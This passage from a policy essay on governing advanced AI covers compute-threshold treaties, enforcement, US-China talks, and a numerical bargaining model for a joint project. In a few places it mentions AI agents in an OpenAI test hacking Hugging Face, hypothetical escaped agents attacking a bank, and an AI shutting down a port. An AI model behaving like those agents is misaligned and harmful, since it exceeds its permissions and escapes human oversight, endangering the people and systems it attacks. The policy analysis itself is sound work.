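| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1,900 |
| 2 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 430 | 5 × 10²³ | 54 |

The training run therefore starts at about the smallest size satellites can reliably find. Three years later, it needs only a few containers of chips at the slower rate, or one at the faster rate. Even today, a cheat could reduce the first run to about 3,200 chips by spreading it over a year.

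*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could keep lowering the limit to compensate for better algorithms. But each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites. After three years at the slower rate, the limit would have fallen to roughly the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download.

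This is also the reason for restricting research, since slower progress in algorithms would keep a threshold useful for longer. But progress can come in sudden jumps that averages hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Even good inspectors could have little warning of another such advance, particularly if a few people made it with ordinary computers.

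### Open models and rival factories

Open models weaken a training limit further because their users can skip most of the training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could recall the released weights, so their draft limits further training.

The limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters looks too high for the rest of their scheme. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. At that rate, someone with a legal, undeclared cluster could reach the limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, in 73 days and then exceed it. A lower limit on clusters would help, but inspectors would then have to find even smaller groups of chips.

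Rival chip industries also pose a problem, because other states might be unable to inspect a chip factory in a country outside the agreement, even if they knew where it was. Koopmanschap and Barten say a frontier chip factory is too large and complex to build secretly today, but such a country would have no need to hide one. Huawei's small output makes this a limited problem for now, and Belfield thinks a complete independent supply chain is years or decades away, though he concedes that denying countries chips gives them a reason to build one.

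### Penalties and rewards

Under the draft treaty, a country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a dangerous project or attack its data centres, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

The Council's unanimity rule also weakens these penalties. Baruch wanted punishments that no country could veto, while this draft gives a veto to the two countries most able to build superintelligence. China could block collective sanctions against itself if it broke the rules. The United States could block a finding of wrongdoing if it bombed a data centre without good reason, but smaller countries could not protect themselves this way.

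Before leaving, a country would also have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The other members might have to enforce this on a government that had changed its mind about the agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Cutting off chip exports is less dangerous than bombing, but it works slowly. A 100-day training run could finish before the country felt any shortage. Belfield is right that old chips soon become uncompetitive, which would matter to a government trying to keep up with the leaders. But a government trying to reach a fixed, dangerous level of capability would be much less affected, because better algorithms would let the same chips do more every year.

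Exclusion also depends on suppliers keeping their restrictions strict. In January 2026, the United States eased licensing for some advanced chips bound for China, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A chip embargo is a weak basis for a treaty if one government can relax the embargo to help its exporters.

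Rewards may hold an agreement together better than threats. Members of the draft treaty could keep buying and using chips under supervision, while non-members could not. *Keep the Future Human* proposes offering members technical support as well. These offers would appeal most to countries that already had the money to build data centres.

### Would a chip cartel make inequality worse?

A system like this would give the countries that make chips power over those that need them. Belfield admits that critics could call it unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would allow only some states to have a dangerous capability. He expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent losing access.

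The objection is even stronger against the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The seabed rule that Reagan objected to required the support of three-quarters of the members, but under this draft the Council could amend the treaty for every member if the United States and China agreed. They could change, for example, how many chips a Nigerian university could keep in its own building.

Defenders can reply that poorer countries have few chips now, and that the United States can already cut them off without having to meet any agreed standard. A published test for certification would be an improvement, particularly if every country that passed it had a legal right to buy chips. Countries that could not make chips would also need a vote on the test and somewhere to appeal. Otherwise, exporters could raise the standard whenever a competitor came close to meeting it.

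Even then, certification would only permit a country to buy chips. Inspectors could easily check the roughly 300 chips that Gitau's estimate implies for Africa, but someone would still have to pay for them.

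## Why would the United States and China agree?

About 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States or China, so an agreement without them would leave most of that compute uninspected and unshared. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had publicly offered to share control of a model or a data centre with the other or with the rest of the world.

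### What Washington wants

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that his government would instead watch the technology through the Department of Justice. The day before the speech, he had posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*.

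In the speech, Trump objected to foreign control, and a president might drop that objection if the United States kept a veto. The view in his post would be harder to overcome through bargaining, because a government that expects to win a single great prize will see a joint project as giving part of it away.

Trump also wants federal documents to say "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI". The use of "SI" in an American statement is therefore not evidence that AI exceeding human abilities is close.

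Trump's administration relies mainly on the companies for safety. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. According to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

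The accord is voluntary for now, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It sets no common test and names no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company could pass a much easier audit than another. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, did not sign. The accord gives foreign governments no right to see the audits, though a later treaty could include one.

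Export controls affect other countries more directly. The United States lets Nvidia sell China some chips, such as the H200, under licence. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened a different rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia with these chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

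The same week, Trump suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. Under that policy, China would stay behind without being cut off, and Nvidia would keep some of its sales. His officials disagree about how strict to be. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips.

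### What Beijing wants

In public, China says nearly the opposite. Xi Jinping said in July that no single country should dominate AI. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "AI for good and for all" and asked for the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China has also founded its own organisation in Shanghai, which offers members training and some access to technology.

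A country that is behind in AI loses little by opposing domination. But China does share some of its AI. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and keep, though they have their own commercial reasons for doing so and their government could tell them to stop.

The Chinese government has shown no interest in sharing control of China's AI companies. Since 2023, Chinese firms have had to register public AI services that could influence opinion and put them through a security assessment, and the services must uphold "core socialist values". China wants the UN to help write international rules, but it has not proposed giving foreigners a vote on what companies such as DeepSeek train. The US and Chinese governments are closer on control rights than their speeches suggest, since each wants to keep authority over its own developers.

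### What the talks have produced

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue and held its first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, citing China's Commerce Ministry. Their governments announced the dialogue at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are almost identical, except that the American text uses "SI" and the Chinese text uses "AI". The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

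On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. If a Chinese laboratory found that its agents had escaped and were attacking an American bank, Beijing would have to admit a failure and reveal something about what its models could do in order to warn Washington. American officials would then have to decide quickly whether to believe the attack was an accident. The channel will be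 much more useful if both sides agree beforehand on what to report and how the other may respond.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that AI must remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but the Chinese account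 does not mention one, so it remains unconfirmed.

The clearest result of the November exchange was a spoken understanding about weapons. It did not define a major military action or provide a way to check what either army does. The governments have not published any shared testing methods. They may still be right to start small. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said of the summit's farm deals that easy agreements can build trust for harder ones (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and incident reports could do the same.

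### What the developers asked for

The heads of American AI companies have asked for more international cooperation than their president wants. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, briefed the UN Security Council. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), they called for cooperation between countries, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Korean news site iNews24 had reported that DeepSeek was also expected, but Aguirre does not list it among the speakers.

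Common tests and disclosure would not change ownership or slow development. Amodei had proposed a slowdown earlier that month, when he called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea but added little detail. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, complained to Stokel-Walker that technology companies ask governments to act together but have not taken a meaningful part in the UN's discussions.

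A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to go first, because its customers would move to a rival. Governments have the same problem.

Other firms have good commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, and cloud companies have to fill the data centres they are building. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta praised the White House accord, which doesn't require anyone to slow down, as a significant step. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded much more worried on 22 November, when he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. Companies that oppose a slowdown don't have to persuade Trump, who said at the Shenzhen summit that he was against anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

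### A bargain with made-up numbers

A simple model can show when two rivals would prefer a joint project to a race. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of real probabilities.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 1, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state thinks it has a chance *p* of winning if the race ends safely, and the race carries a catastrophe risk *r*. Racing is then worth *p*(1 − *r*) to it. A share *s* of a joint project with a lower risk *q* is worth *s*(1 − *q*). The state accepts only if:

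*s* ≥ *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*)

Suppose the United States thinks it has a 70% chance of winning an AI race, and China thinks it has a 50% chance. Both think the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and a joint project carries a 5% risk.

- **American demand:** 0.7 × 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.59
- **Chinese demand:** 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.42

Together they want 1.01, slightly more than the whole project, so no deal is possible even though both believe racing is four times as dangerous. If they thought the race carried a 30% risk, their demands would total 0.88, leaving 0.12 unclaimed.

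| What the two governments believe | American demand | Chinese demand | Total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race risk 20% | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.01 | None |
| Race risk 30% | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Race risk 20%, with chances of 60% and 40% | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Race risk 5% in Washington, 30% in Beijing | 0.70 | 0.37 | 1.07 | None |
| Race risk 30%, joint project risk 15% | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

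Totals are rounded after adding. Unless the table gives other figures, the chances of winning are 70% and 50%, and the joint project's risk is 5%.

Over-optimism is a major obstacle to a deal. The two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning the race add up to 120%, so at least one government is wrong. If the estimates added up to 100%, a deal would be possible whenever the race was riskier than the joint project. At 120%, a deal is possible only if the race carries a risk of at least about 21%. General Groves was similarly over-optimistic about the atomic bomb when he thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build one.

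An agreement would also require both governments to take the risk seriously. Even if China put the risk from the race at 30%, the United States would have to put it at 14% or more to agree. Trump has called AI "almost completely good" and compares warnings about it to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses, so he probably puts the risk much lower.

The 0.12 is also the most that other countries could receive. The United States and China could instead divide it between themselves, and both would still prefer the deal to racing. Even if they gave all of it away, nearly four-fifths of humanity would share 12%, and each American or Chinese person would have about 28 times as much as anyone else.

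The other countries would have a weak bargaining position, because a safer project would benefit them even if they got no share of it. In the 30% case, their chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 70% to 95%. If Brazil's government, for example, threatened to oppose the deal unless it got more money, carrying out the threat would make its own citizens less safe.

### What the formula leaves out

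The formula assumes that the loser of a race gets nothing. If the winner were certain to give the loser a fifth of the prize, overconfidence would matter less. At a 20% race risk, the American demand would fall from 0.59 to 0.52 while China's stayed at 0.42, making a deal possible. The early promise to share a windfall that Bostrom and colleagues recommend could therefore help bring about a joint project as well as compensate the losers.

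But China has to believe that the United States will keep its promise. In the 30% case, suppose the United States offers China 45% of a joint project, and China thinks there is a one in four chance that the Americans will seize the project once it succeeds and pay nothing. The offer is then worth only about 34% to China, less than the 37% it demands. To offset that risk, the United States would have to promise 49%, which added to its own 52% exceeds 100%. Economists and political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would gain from a bargain, but the side that becomes stronger cannot prove today that it will keep its word later. Divided keys and shared off switches are meant to make seizure harder, but China would have to trust those too.

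Governments may also care more about being ahead than about how much they have. Trump wrote of America's lead over China, "I'm going to keep it that way". Suppose both governments cared only about their lead and counted a catastrophe that ruined both as a draw. China, which expects an even race, would insist on a share at least as large as America's. The United States, which expects to win more often than it loses, would insist on a larger share than China's. No division could satisfy both unless the race were certain to end in catastrophe. Real governments presumably care about survival too, but even a moderate concern with relative position would narrow the range of deals both would accept.

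The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but neither is one. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump's term ends in January 2029 and a joint AGI project would have to outlast it. The United States would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty. After the Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A law that did this would restrain American companies, but it would not require them to share anything with foreigners. Some of its supporters might also dislike a joint project as much as Trump does.

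Trade politics is a more immediate problem. The AI dialogue is part of the economic consultations led by Bessent and He, so a tariff dispute could interrupt talks about escaped agents. After the November chip rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Linking AI to trade also has an advantage, because negotiators could offer chips or soybeans in return for safety measures. But safety measures agreed in return for chips may last only as long as the chip sales do.

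### Treaties and the speed of AI

Shared institutions have usually taken years to create, even when the founders wanted the same thing.

| Institution | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI organisation | Chinese proposal, July 2025 | Signing, July 2026 | 1 year |
| Intelsat | American law, 1962 | Interim agreements, 1964 | 2 years |
| CERN | Planning council agreed, February 1952 | Convention in force, September 1954 | 2 years 7 months |
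| International Atomic Energy Agency | American plan, 1946 | Agency founded, 1957 | 11 years |
| International Seabed Authority | Pardo's speech, 1967 | Authority opens, 1994 | 27 years |

The quickest agreements were between friendly states or required little of their members. A joint project between the United States and China would require a great deal from rivals, so reaching an agreement in two years would be fast.

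Over two years of negotiations, at recent rates, the world's stock of AI compute would grow about sixfold and better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given capability to a ninth. If the largest training runs grew in line with the stock, their effective compute would be more than 50 times what it was when negotiations began. Any training limit in the first draft would be badly out of date by the signing. Each side's chance of winning would also keep changing while the negotiators bargained over shares, and a government that was pulling ahead would have a reason to delay.

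The UN is unlikely to move faster. Oweke says governments can next review the UN's scientific panel and dialogue in 2027 or 2028, and he calls persuading the United States to support the UN politically "an extremely uphill task".

The Cold War offers a more encouraging example. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline the following June and a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, which took effect in October 1963. The test ban came quickly because diplomats had been discussing one since 1958 and because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspectors. A fast agreement on AI might likewise cover only what each side could check for itself, such as very large data centres, and leave ownership for later.

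### What might move them

Middle powers have some leverage because a race depends on their equipment. Suppose they could credibly threaten to delay supplies to any country that refused a joint project, and this reduced the value of racing by 10%. In the 20% case, the two powers' combined demands would fall from 1.01 to 0.91. A modest threat could then make a deal possible and leave a little for the middle powers.

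The threat would be hard to carry out because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to act together against an ally that protects most of them. So far the Dutch have used their position to help the United States, by refusing to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Washington can also make its own threats, as the November chip rule shows, and a middle power that withheld equipment could lose its supply of American chips. Even so, a credible joint position would give these countries more influence than separate appeals.

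President Macron suggested another approach at the General Assembly in September. He said nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers and asked countries to pool money and computing power to build an open frontier model, according to iNews24. A good model would give those countries access to AI that neither Washington nor Beijing could withdraw. It might also make both governments less confident that winning the race would bring them all the benefits. But it would add another competitor, and if that sped up the others, the race could become more dangerous.

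A serious accident could change beliefs faster than any negotiation. This idea had a small trial in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face. In September the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and Hugging Face's chief executive went to the Security Council. But Trump rejected international control the day after the declaration. The incident may have helped produce the accord and the warning channel, but it did not persuade the United States or China to give up any control.

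A deadlier accident might have more effect, depending on whom the two governments blamed. If an AI system shut down the port of Shanghai and investigators traced the fault to a training method that American laboratories also used, both governments would have reason to think racing was riskier than they had assumed. If Chinese officials concluded instead that the United States had attacked them, they would probably speed up their own programme. The two governments therefore have good reason to agree now on how to investigate incidents, because neither is likely to trust the other's account during a crisis. An accident could also make winning the race look more valuable by showing how powerful AI had become.

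The opportunity for an agreement after an AI disaster could also be as short as it was after Hiroshima, so diplomats who began drafting only then might not finish in time.
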